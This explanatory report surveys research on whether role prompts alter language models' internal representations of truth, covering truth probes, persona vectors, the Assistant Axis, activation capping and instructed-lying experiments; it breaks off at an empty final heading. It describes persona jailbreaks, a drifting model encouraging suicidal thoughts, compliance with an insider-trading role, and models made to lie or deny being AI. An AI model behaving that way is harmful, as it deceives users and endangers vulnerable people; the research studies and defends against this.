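# Do role prompts change what a language model represents internally, or only what it says?

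## What would it mean for a role to change more than a model's words?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its output depends heavily on the character that developers or users assign to it. A chat model will normally say that the Earth orbits the Sun, but it will deny this when playing Aristotle. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) use this example in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* to ask how far the effect of a role extends. The role may change only the model's wording, while the network still represents the correct claim as true. Or it may also change the network's internal processing, so that the network treats "the Sun orbits the Earth" much as it ordinarily treats true sentences. The text is the same in both cases, but anyone trying to detect a model's falsehoods by examining its internals would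 have something to find only in the first.

A model's persona is the character it speaks as, including that character's claimed identity, beliefs, values and manner. A role prompt is the instruction that assigns a persona. It usually sits in the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's first message. For example, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a prompt for Charles Darwin that sets him in Victorian England around 1882, describes a modest and evidence-driven way of speaking, rules out any knowledge of DNA, and forbids the model to mention that it is an AI. A role prompt changes the network's input but not its weights, the numbers set during training.

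### Activations and probes

The network receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the network computes a list of numbers for that token, called activations. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer. A mechanism called attention lets each token's activations draw on all the tokens before it, so a system prompt affects the activations of every token that follows.

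A role prompt therefore always changes a model's activations, as does a greeting or a stray comma. A more useful question is whether the role prompt preserves particular information in those activations, such as whether a statement is true. "Internal representation" here means information of that kind.

To find it, researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. They collect short statements whose truth nobody disputes, half of them true ("The city of Paris is in France") and half false. They run each one through the model and save the activations at one layer and one token, normally the last, since only that position has had access to the whole sentence. Then they fit a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. Sturgeon and colleagues used 800 true and 800 false statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth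 Directions in LLMs*, write the resulting probe in a form that comes down to two lines:

score = w · (h − μ)

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Here h is the list of activations for one statement, μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights that the regression learns. A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, a score of +2 to 88% and a score of −2 to 12%. Geometrically, w is an arrow in a space of several thousand dimensions, and the score measures how far along it a statement lies. Researchers call this arrow the truth direction.

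The usual measure of a probe's performance is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means that every true statement scores higher than every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. Unlike accuracy, which is the share of statements that land on the correct side of the cut-off between "true" and "false", AUC does not depend on where that cut-off lies.

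Once a model is in role, researchers can apply the original probe unchanged (a frozen probe) to test whether the original direction still separates true statements from false ones. They can also train a new probe on activations from the role condition (a retrained probe) to test whether any direction separates them.

### Where the truth direction came from

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that one set of early truth probes failed on statements containing the word "not", which suggested that the probes had detected something only correlated with truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded in *The Geometry of Truth* with cleaner data, building simple statements from templates. These statements matched a city with a country or a Spanish word with an English meaning, or compared two numbers, and some were negated or compound. Marks and Tegmark then looked for a representation of truth in LLaMA-2,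 an older family of open models.

To decide which activations to probe, Marks and Tegmark took a prompt that ended in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and replaced single activations with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Some of the swaps that moved the model's verdict towards "true" were over the last word and the full stop of the sentence, so they applied their probes there. In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, a probe trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. They also trained probes to tell likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on some data where truth and likelihood diverge, so the truth direction is more than a measure of how plausible a sentence sounds.

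Marks and Tegmark acknowledged a limit that matters a great deal for role-play. For uncontroversial statements, truth and common belief coincide, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. Common belief varies with the setting of the text (Aristotle's astronomy was once widely accepted), so a probe that tracks it could react strongly to a role prompt even if the model's representation of truth didn't change.

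Later work has made the truth direction look less universal. Poulis and colleagues probed every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they report in most detail, truth became readable in early to middle layers for simple facts and much later for arithmetic. They also found that instructing a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe learns. Studies of roles therefore need to compare a role prompt with a neutral prompt, because even an instruction that assigns no character can change the direction. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that a model contains directions of every degree of generality, some valid across many kinds of truth and some for only one. In November, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) still listed as an open question whether factual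 correctness lies along a single line or in a richer space.

### Five outcomes that "distortion" runs together

Suppose that a frozen probe gives every true statement a score of +2 and every false one a score of −2 when the model plays no role, with the cut-off at 0. Adding a role prompt before the statements could have at least five different effects, and the word "distortion" does not distinguish between them.

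| Outcome under the role | Scores (true / false) | Frozen probe, accuracy | Frozen probe, AUC | Retrained probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | +2 / −2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Every score shifts by −5 | −3 / −7 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| The sign reverses | −2 / +2 | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| The information is lost | same spread for both | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The information stays but no longer guides the answer | +2 / −2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

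The constant shift leaves the four-point gap between true and false statements intact, but the frozen probe now labels every statement false, so its accuracy falls to chance. This could be mistaken for the model no longer representing the difference between true and false, but moving the cut-off from 0 to −5 restores perfect accuracy. A chat format can cause a similar shift without any role. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on bare sentences and then applied them to sentences inside a chat format. The format moved the scores but largely preserved their ranking, with an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of the smaller Qwen 3 8B. At layers 24 to 30 of the Llama model, the same transfer fell to chance, so whether the ranking survives depends on the layer.

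Their remedy is to calibrate:

calibrated score = (score − average false score) / (average true score − average false score)

The average false statement then scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, however much the raw scores have shifted. In the toy case after the shift, false statements average −7 and true ones −3. If a false claim that the persona would endorse has a raw score of −6, its calibrated score is 0.25. If its calibrated score was 0 before the role prompt, the claim has moved a quarter of the way towards the average true statement, although its raw score fell from −2 to −6. This change in the calibrated score is the calibrated lift. Sturgeon and colleagues use it to measure whether playing Darwin moves a claim such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" closer to true.

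A reversal is less alarming than it looks, because an AUC of 0 carries as much information as an AUC of 1, and flipping the sign of every score turns one into the other. A reversal can also occur when no lie or role is involved. Marks and Tegmark found that "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but along the same direction in the 70-billion-parameter version. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on negated ones. Its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Their explanation is that the early layers had not yet computed truth, and that the probe had learned a feature whose relation to truth flips when a "not" appears. So a reversed reading may occur because the model's representation has reversed or because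 the probe learned the wrong feature in training.

Loss of information is the hardest conclusion to establish. A frozen probe scoring 0.5 is not enough, because the information may have moved to another direction. Ying and colleagues found an example in sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its own earlier answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on ordinary truths reached an AUC of only about 0.55 on these lies, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, so the information was still there. Even a retrained probe scoring 0.5 shows only that no linear probe works at that layer and token. A retrained probe can also seem to find information that isn't there, because with thousands of numbers per token it can fit accidental patterns in a small training set. Its score therefore means little unless it is measured on statements that were not in the training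 set.

The last row of the table has the same numbers as the first, and no probe can tell the two cases apart because a probe only reads activations. Researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes, either by adding a direction (steering) or removing one (ablation). If a model in role still relies on its truth direction, pushing a statement's activations along that direction should change the answer. If the answer doesn't change even though the probe is perfectly accurate, the model probably isn't using the information, though a badly chosen direction or too weak a push would give the same result.

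Marks and Tegmark ran this kind of test on models without a role. They added the truth direction to the activations of false statements, subtracted it from those of true ones, and asked the model to label each statement. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels a false statement "true" as confidently as it labels real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the average false statement to the average true one scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for the reverse. A direction from logistic regression on the same data scored 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the test statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show how strongly its direction influences the model's answers. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made a model more confident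 in correct answers, while steering along the most general direction slightly worsened its performance. They suggest that the general direction may play no part in producing truthful output.

### Models as role-players

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a dialogue model is normally playing a part, even without a role prompt. The base model has learned only to predict text. To turn it into a chatbot, developers start the conversation with a hidden preamble describing a user and a helpful assistant, and the model continues the script as such a character plausibly would. In their account, the model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and each new sentence narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. If the user regenerates the final answer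 of a model that claims to have thought of an object, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies just as well.

On this view, the model has no authentic voice underneath its roles; it is role-play "all the way down". Its plain answer about the Earth and its denial of that answer when playing Aristotle are both performances, so the experiments compare one role with another. It is still an empirical question whether the activations favour one of them. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no stance on whether characters have explicit representations inside the network, and that it is unclear how later fine-tuning affects their picture.

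They also hold that it makes little sense to speak literally of a dialogue model's beliefs. "Belief" is best taken as shorthand for dispositions that can be measured: a truth probe's reading when the model processes a claim, whether the model stands by the claim under challenge, and whether it reasons from the claim elsewhere. Sturgeon and colleagues use the word this way, in the spirit of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means describing a system as if it had beliefs because doing so predicts what it will do.

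*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the role-play view to current AI assistants. The three work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say the basic idea is not original to them. As they formally state *the persona selection model*, pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas. Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, then uses each example as evidence, giving more weight to personas that would have produced the desired response and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it again. In this account, a role prompt can be understood as very strong evidence about who is speaking.

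On this account, something inside the network should change with the role. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models use the same internal representations for the assistant as for characters in stories, and that injecting the features for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm brings out those traits in the assistant. But this evidence concerns how models represent character, and it doesn't settle whether a role also changes how they represent facts. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an author, and a novelist can write a character who is convinced the Earth doesn't move without forgetting any astronomy. They are also unsure how complete their account is, and in particular whether anything besides the persona steers an assistant's behaviour.

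### Truth as a property of speakers

A second idea makes it more plausible that a role could disturb the representation of truth itself. Nobody labels pre-training text as true or false, so it is puzzling that models can separate the two. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024, first posted in 2023) suggest that models do this by inferring what kind of speaker produced the text. No source on the internet is right about everything, but reliable sources tend to resemble one another, for instance in formality and in the facts they agree on. A network that learns to predict such text may group reliable sources into a truthful persona and unreliable ones into an untruthful persona. It would then infer from the context which persona fits and continue the text accordingly.

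Joshi and colleagues tested this first on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They trained a probe on the model's activations for the question alone, before it had written anything, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, peaked at about 65%, clearly better than guessing but not reliable. They then fine-tuned the model on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other questions, which had no facts in common with the first set, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, so part of the effect may be specific to TruthfulQA and its phrasing.

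Their arithmetic experiment comes closer to showing a cause, because they controlled the training data. They invented four operators, each with a correct and an incorrect meaning, so that applying one to 3 and 2 might correctly give 5 (addition) or incorrectly give 1 (subtraction). Artificial "agents" wrote equations with these operators, and a small network learned to predict them. In one version, two agents were mostly right about all four operators and a third was mostly wrong, so the data contained a truthful persona. In the other, each of the three was right about only two operators, with little overlap. The network was also shown four further agents using three of the operators and had to predict their behaviour on the fourth. With a truthful persona in the data, it predicted that the agent who had been right so far would be right again, and likewise for the agent who had been wrong.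 Without one, this pattern did not appear. The network even predicted that the most truthful new agent would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar agent in the training data did.

The experiment shows that a network can learn truthfulness as a trait of speakers, but not that large models learn it that way. The synthetic equations include the agent's name, whereas a reader of real text has to infer who the agent is. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know which features define the truthful persona. If the main one is a formal, encyclopaedic style, a role prompt for a dignified ancient philosopher might not disrupt the persona at all.

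In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) left style out of the problem and assumed only that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false with false. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict. Under that assumption, a network can better predict the second statement if it works out whether the first is true. They trained a one-layer network on pairs of invented facts, 99% of them correct, and it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training. A linear separation between true and false appeared only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the network learned to lower its confidence in the memorised answer after a false statement.

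Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same sensitivity in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pre-trained model. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true sentences, cut the probability of the correct completion by a factor of 4.55. When they added the truth direction to the activations at layer 11, that probability tended to rise again, even with the false sentences in place. The experiment didn't ask the model to play a role, but an anti-factual persona, one whose beliefs contradict established fact, fills the context with similar false statements.

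## What does a role prompt change inside the model?

Any prompt changes a model's activations, so the change from a role prompt is meaningful only if each role shifts them in its own direction, and that direction stays much the same across questions. Researchers have found such shifts in several families of open models, so role prompts change more than the text a model produces. It is harder to say what the shifts represent. They might encode only who is speaking and in what manner, or they might also affect what the model represents about the world.

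### How to extract a persona direction

Much of this work builds on persona vectors, a method that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025 for traits such as malice and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out the procedure. For the trait "evil", the researcher writes some prompts that call for the trait and others that suppress it, and has the model answer the same questions under both. A second language model, the judge, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards the answers that fall short on either. The last step is to average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each kind of prompt, and subtract:

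persona vector = average activations (trait) − average activations (opposite)

The subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions. Adding a multiple of the vector to the activations makes the model's answers more malicious, even without a prompt to be malicious.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the method to 17 snapshots from the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training and could steer the finished chat model. The vectors changed considerably after that, and the early ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pre-training (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end. The results fit the persona selection model, in which post-training selects from characters the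 model learned during pre-training.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters rather than single traits in three open models, Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The 275 roles included *gamer*, *consultant*, *ghost* and *hive*. For each role, the models answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question topic was people who take credit for others' work. A judge model sorted the answers into those fully in role, those partly in role (where the model still called itself an AI) and the rest. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer activations over the tokens of each role's answers, keeping full and partial role-play separate, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

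To find the main differences among the roles, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average role vector and ran a principal component analysis. This finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first 4 directions covered 70% of the variation among the roles in Gemma, compared with the first 8 in Qwen and the first 19 in Llama. But in ordinary chat answers, the components of this "persona space" accounted for only 19% to 34% of the total variation in activations. They suggest that the rest carries the answer's content and syntax.

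The largest component was almost the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lay towards one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' default persona, the Assistant, sat very close to the consultants' extreme, while on the other leading components it fell somewhere in the middle. Because the largest component might mean something else in another model, Lu and colleagues defined the axis directly:

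Assistant Axis = average activations (default Assistant) − average of the fully in-role vectors

The role vectors may partly record the style of the answers rather than an internal character, because they are averages taken over those answers, and a ghost's answers contain different words from a consultant's. Lu and colleagues ran answers from Gemma's chat version through the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, and obtained nearly identical role vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99. They conclude that the directions probably come from pre-training, but vectors that mainly recorded style would give the same result. The directions can also be applied to text the model didn't write. For *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), researchers had a model read 1,652 pieces of human advice and compared its activations with 275 role directions.

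Steering gives better evidence that the axis does more than record style. Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near the Assistant end, which models usually play while still identifying as an AI. In the debugger role, Qwen normally gives its name as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. When they steered its activations away from the Assistant end, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. In the economist role, the steered model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended towards nonhuman identities, and Llama took on human and nonhuman ones equally often. Under strong enough steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose. The role prompts were the same with and without steering, so steering caused the change in self-description.

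Llama 3.3 70B often took on a human identity without any steering. As a planner, it called itself Ethan Thompson. But when asked as an engineer whether it was a large language model, it said it was both a language model and an engineer, and as an economist it confirmed that it was role-playing. Lu and colleagues write that it "seems to be aware that it is role-playing". A selection of answers from different roles is weak evidence of awareness, but it does show that a model can adopt a human role and still answer correctly when asked directly what it is. After Lu and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, it denied being a language model when playing the engineer.

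### Drift and activation capping

A model can also move along the axis when nobody has assigned it a role. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, each up to 15 turns long, with other language models playing the user. All three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

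The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, which suggests that "drift" is not mainly a slow build-up. Practical questions could move a model back toward the Assistant. Qwen at first complied with a prompt that made it a broker of insider-trading tips. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the Assistant's range, and it refused a question about fake passports in half of the reruns.

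A model's distance from the Assistant only partly predicts whether it will behave harmfully. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request in the next turn. Qwen's position on the axis after the first answer correlated moderately with how often it complied (r = 0.39 to 0.52). The *angel* and *demon* roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

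To limit this movement, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping. If h is the list of activations at a layer, v the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ a threshold, the rule is:

new h = h + v · max(τ − h·v, 0)

The product h·v measures how far the activations lie towards the Assistant. With a threshold of 5, the rule adds three units of v when h·v is 2 and changes nothing when h·v is 7. The actual threshold is the 25th percentile of h·v across the recorded answers, which is about where the default Assistant's average lies. The rule applies to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

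They tested capping on jailbreak prompts, which tried to get around a model's safety training by assigning it a persona such as a violent eco-extremist. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked alone. Capping cut the harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. When asked to play the insider-trading broker, capped Qwen refused the user's requests or redirected them to ethical alternatives, but it still accepted the role, so its activations could stay near the Assistant while it spoke as another character.

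These experiments tested non-frontier models in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the axis's geometry differs across languages.

### Does a persona replace the Assistant?

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to examine whether a persona replaces the Assistant or builds on it, which a position on one axis can't show. SAEs split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Single features are often easier to interpret than raw activations.

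Danilov and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model with 34 layers, in three settings. The model answered emotional messages as the default Assistant, answered similar messages as one of four personas, or wrote a story about a character with a given emotion. The personas were a janitor at a CD store, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy, each assigned by one line beginning "You are". The researchers recorded features at the tokens between the user's turn and the model's, and at the words "you" and "I". They kept features that were active often enough and differed between settings, and tested most of them against rewordings of the prompt. These steps reduced thousands of features per layer to 108 at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

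To find out what each feature does, researchers steered the model by amplifying or suppressing the feature on 12 test prompts. They had a judge model describe the effect and checked the labels by hand. Steering with 15 of the features brought out the Assistant, for example by making a character offer help or mention being an AI. Steering the same way with 50 random directions per layer never had this effect.

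Many of the Assistant's features remained active when the model played a role. Those linked to its habits were active in 82% of the Assistant's samples on average and in 57% of the role-play samples, but almost never in stories. One of them, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every persona, including the dog. A feature linked to being an artificial system or language model was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. The pattern recurred in Llama-3.1-8B with separately trained SAEs, where the Assistant's trait and identity features were active in 74% of Assistant samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories.

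Danilov and colleagues also identified two features at layer 9 of Gemma that they associate with an "immersive simulation mode" during role-play. One was active in 8% of Assistant samples and in more than 90% of samples for each persona. Suppressing both features made the output read like an assistant attempting to portray a character, and amplifying them made the character more vivid. The features could also become active without a role prompt, especially when users expressed stress or anger. In a small test with emotional conversations, Gemma entered this mode immediately, while Llama reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn. This resembles the drift that Lu and colleagues measured.

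Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona keeps a core of the Assistant and adds an immersive state and its own content. The comparison with stories supports this less than it seems to, because a persona in a chat has a user to answer, unlike a character in a story. A feature for offering comfort could therefore reflect the task of replying to someone, and the emotional messages would make that feature more likely to activate. That explanation works less well for the feature linked to being a language model, since a dog doesn't need it to reply. But "You are a dog named Poppy" is a minimal instruction, and a detailed prompt that forbids any mention of AI might leave less of the core in place.

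### Testing whether a role vector represents the role

A role vector could also be an artefact. It might vary from run to run, or it might capture a subject instead of a role, since a lawyer's answers tend to be about law. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, checked for both problems with six occupations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every role answered the same 90 questions, 15 from its own field and 75 from the fields of other roles. For each question they computed:

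effect of the role = activations under the role prompt − activations under the default prompt

They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to answers that expressed the role clearly and the same total weight to each of the two groups of questions.

The vectors were stable when answers were sampled randomly, with average cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.98 across 30 separate extractions of the same role. Roles in the same field also had distinct vectors. Those for a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built one vector from questions in a role's own field and another from the remaining questions, to separate role from subject. In Qwen, the two vectors had an average similarity of 0.79 when they came from the same role and 0.37 when they came from different roles. In Llama, the averages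 were closer, at 0.77 and 0.55, and the cashier vectors built from questions outside the cashier's field often matched the wrong role.

On questions outside a role's own field, the model's activations were a more reliable sign of the role than its text. At most 35% of answers to these questions were fully in role under any condition, but vectors built from the activations matched the right role for all six occupations in Qwen and five of the six in Llama. These vectors came only from answers that the judge had rated at least partly in role, so the contrast is weaker than the figures suggest.

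Adding a vector to the activations, with no role prompt, raised the share of Qwen's answers that were coherent and fully in role from 9% to 32%. Overall, this worked about as well as a role prompt, though the prompt did much better on questions from the role's own field (80% against 56%). In Llama, the largest gain was seven percentage points, although its vectors had passed nearly all the same tests. A stable trace of a role therefore doesn't guarantee that the model's answers depend on it.

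Between 36% and 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six occupations. That direction might point away from the Assistant, but Sampedro Mazon and colleagues didn't compare it with the Assistant Axis. In Qwen, the role prompt also replaced the default line that states the model's identity, so the vectors may partly encode that line's absence. The part specific to each role produced most of the steering effect, with a gain of 17 points by itself, compared with 4 for the common part.

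### Where the information lies

In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers that best separate one kind of persona from another. They gave three 32-layer models statements that did or didn't fit 14 personality traits, ethical theories and political views. At the last token of each statement, the activations for the two groups were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. Raw distances can mislead because activations tend to grow with depth. But the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two groups separate regardless of scale, also rose in Llama 3 8B. For agreeableness, it went from 0.50 at layer 1 to 0.79 at layer 31.

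Political views had the most distinctive activations in Llama's last layer, with 2% to 6% unique to each view. The ethical theories overlapped more, sharing about 18% of the activations. The models only read statements of these views and were not prompted to adopt them, so the experiment shows where models recognize a viewpoint. Playing a character could involve other layers.

The experiments with role prompts do find traces in earlier layers. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues obtained their separable vectors for Llama at layer 12 of 32, and Danilov and colleagues found the immersive features at layer 9 of 34 in Gemma. The information becomes more specific with depth. The Assistant and the four personas shared 24 of the selected features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. The number of features for particular concepts, such as teaching or machinery, rose from 2 to 24 to 42 over the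 same layers. The network seems to represent early on that it is playing a part, and to represent the content of that part later.

### An added signal or a wider change?

All of this could be true while the model's knowledge of facts stays exactly as it was. Suppose that a role prompt adds the same list of numbers p to the activations for every statement. The score from a truth probe then becomes:

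w · (h + p − μ) = w · (h − μ) + w · p

This is the constant shift described earlier, which doesn't change how the statements rank. If p is perpendicular to the truth direction, the extra term is zero and the scores don't change. A model could therefore have a strong, stable persona signal and an intact representation of truth.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) present evidence that role prompts can do more than add a constant to a model's activations. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, and recorded its layer 24 activations for 9,493 common words. They took these at the final token of the prompt, mostly before the model had written anything, so the activations mostly can't be explained by text already produced in role. They also built 33 axes of meaning, such as good–bad and liberal–conservative,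 by subtracting the activations for words at one pole from those for words at the other.

With no system prompt, the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were almost perpendicular. Under the liberal persona, the "liberal" end aligned with "good" (cosine 0.39), and under the conservative persona the "conservative" end did (0.47). Adding a constant p to every representation can't explain this, because p would cancel in the subtraction that defines each axis. The changes were similar across eight models and resembled the differences between simpler word models trained on liberal and conservative texts. However, much of the geometry did not change. For example, "lawyer" remained close to "attorney" under both personas.

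Kozlowski and colleagues used activations from the token just before the answer, where the network is computing its next words, so the activations may partly reflect what the persona is about to say. When they averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt instead, the differences between the personas had nearly the same pattern (r = 0.95) but were about half as large.

Kozlowski and colleagues also trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements without a persona, then applied them to disputed statements under the political prompts. The probes' outputs shifted towards the persona's side. The disputed statements covered subjects such as election fraud and climate change, and were labelled by which party would probably endorse them, not by whether they were true. The result doesn't show that the model would also change its representation of a settled fact, such as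 that the Earth orbits the Sun, when given a persona that denies it.

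## Does an instruction to lie erase the true answer?

The simplest test of whether a role prompt changes how a model internally represents settled facts doesn't involve a character. The researcher uses a system prompt to tell the model that it is dishonest and must answer incorrectly, then asks it whether Paris is in France. This is an adversarial system prompt, one intended to make a model act against its usual honesty or values.

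A model that always obeys an instruction to lie can't have lost the true answer. If it replies "False" to every true statement and "True" to every false one, reversing its replies gives the correct answers, so its activations must carry that information through to the output. An accuracy of 50% wouldn't show this, because a model can reach it by guessing or by repeating one word. But even perfect obedience doesn't show whether the network also represents the truth separately from the answer it is about to give, or at what point it turns one into the other.

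### Honest and lying prompts in Llama 2

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, suggested that a lying model first estimates whether a statement is true and then negates the estimate. They studied the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70b-chat. To make sure the model could classify the statements correctly, they kept only those that a smaller version had labeled correctly with a probability above 85%.

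It was surprisingly hard to make the model lie. Under most lying prompts it seemed to answer "False" far too often, because when it lied about false statements, it often put filler such as "That's simple!" before the word "True". Campbell and colleagues fixed this by writing the start of the reply themselves ("Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely"). The model was then correct over 95% of the time with their best honest prompts and less than 5% of the time with their best lying prompts. The instruction's wording also mattered. When a prompt only told the model to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, it still answered 81% to 91% of questions about scientific facts correctly.

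They then trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention, and tested each probe under the prompt it wasn't trained on. In the early-middle layers, many probes transferred well, with accuracy up to about 90%. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell to as low as 10%, and the weights of probes trained under the two prompts pointed in nearly opposite directions.

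Campbell and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They ran the same statement under both prompts and copied activations from the honest run into the lying run, five layers at a time, over the last 25 tokens. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised the lying model's accuracy from 2% to 63%. They then searched those layers head by head on 50 statements and found that only 46 of the 320 heads made a difference. Patching these 46, 0.9% of the network's heads, raised accuracy to 83%, more than patching all the heads in the five layers. Patching the same heads also worked with other lying prompts and topics, though unevenly. With the original lying prompt, accuracy on statements about inventions rose only from 20% to 40%.

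The patching shows where the answer is determined in the network. The early probes that transferred are better evidence that the lying run still contained the truth, because the patch brings in the honest run's answer. Much of the switch also happens before the final token, the only one the probes read. Patching the final token alone raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to only 9%, while patching the last 15 tokens raised it to 70%. Campbell and colleagues do not establish whether what reverses is a representation of truth, of the intention to lie, or of the answer word.

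### Models that make mistakes for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". Fine-tuning changes the weights, so this isn't a pure test of role prompting, but the name in the prompt determines which behaviour appears.

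Bob's errors follow their own rules. For example, he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich. A model can work out that answer from the city's longitude alone, without first computing the true answer as it would have to if it were negating the truth. Finding the correct answer inside the network is therefore more informative in Bob's case, because his task doesn't require the network to keep it.

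Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They measured success as:

gap recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained to predict the correct answers in Alice's contexts, and the floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's errors in Bob's contexts. The best method, a logistic regression that compares the activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. When trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it recovered 75%. Its AUC in that test was 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

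These results come from middle layers. In later layers, the frozen probes sometimes tracked what the model was going to say instead of what was true. But even the final layer still encoded the correct answers, since a probe trained on them in Bob's contexts reached an AUC of 0.862 there, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's.

### How many models obeyed?

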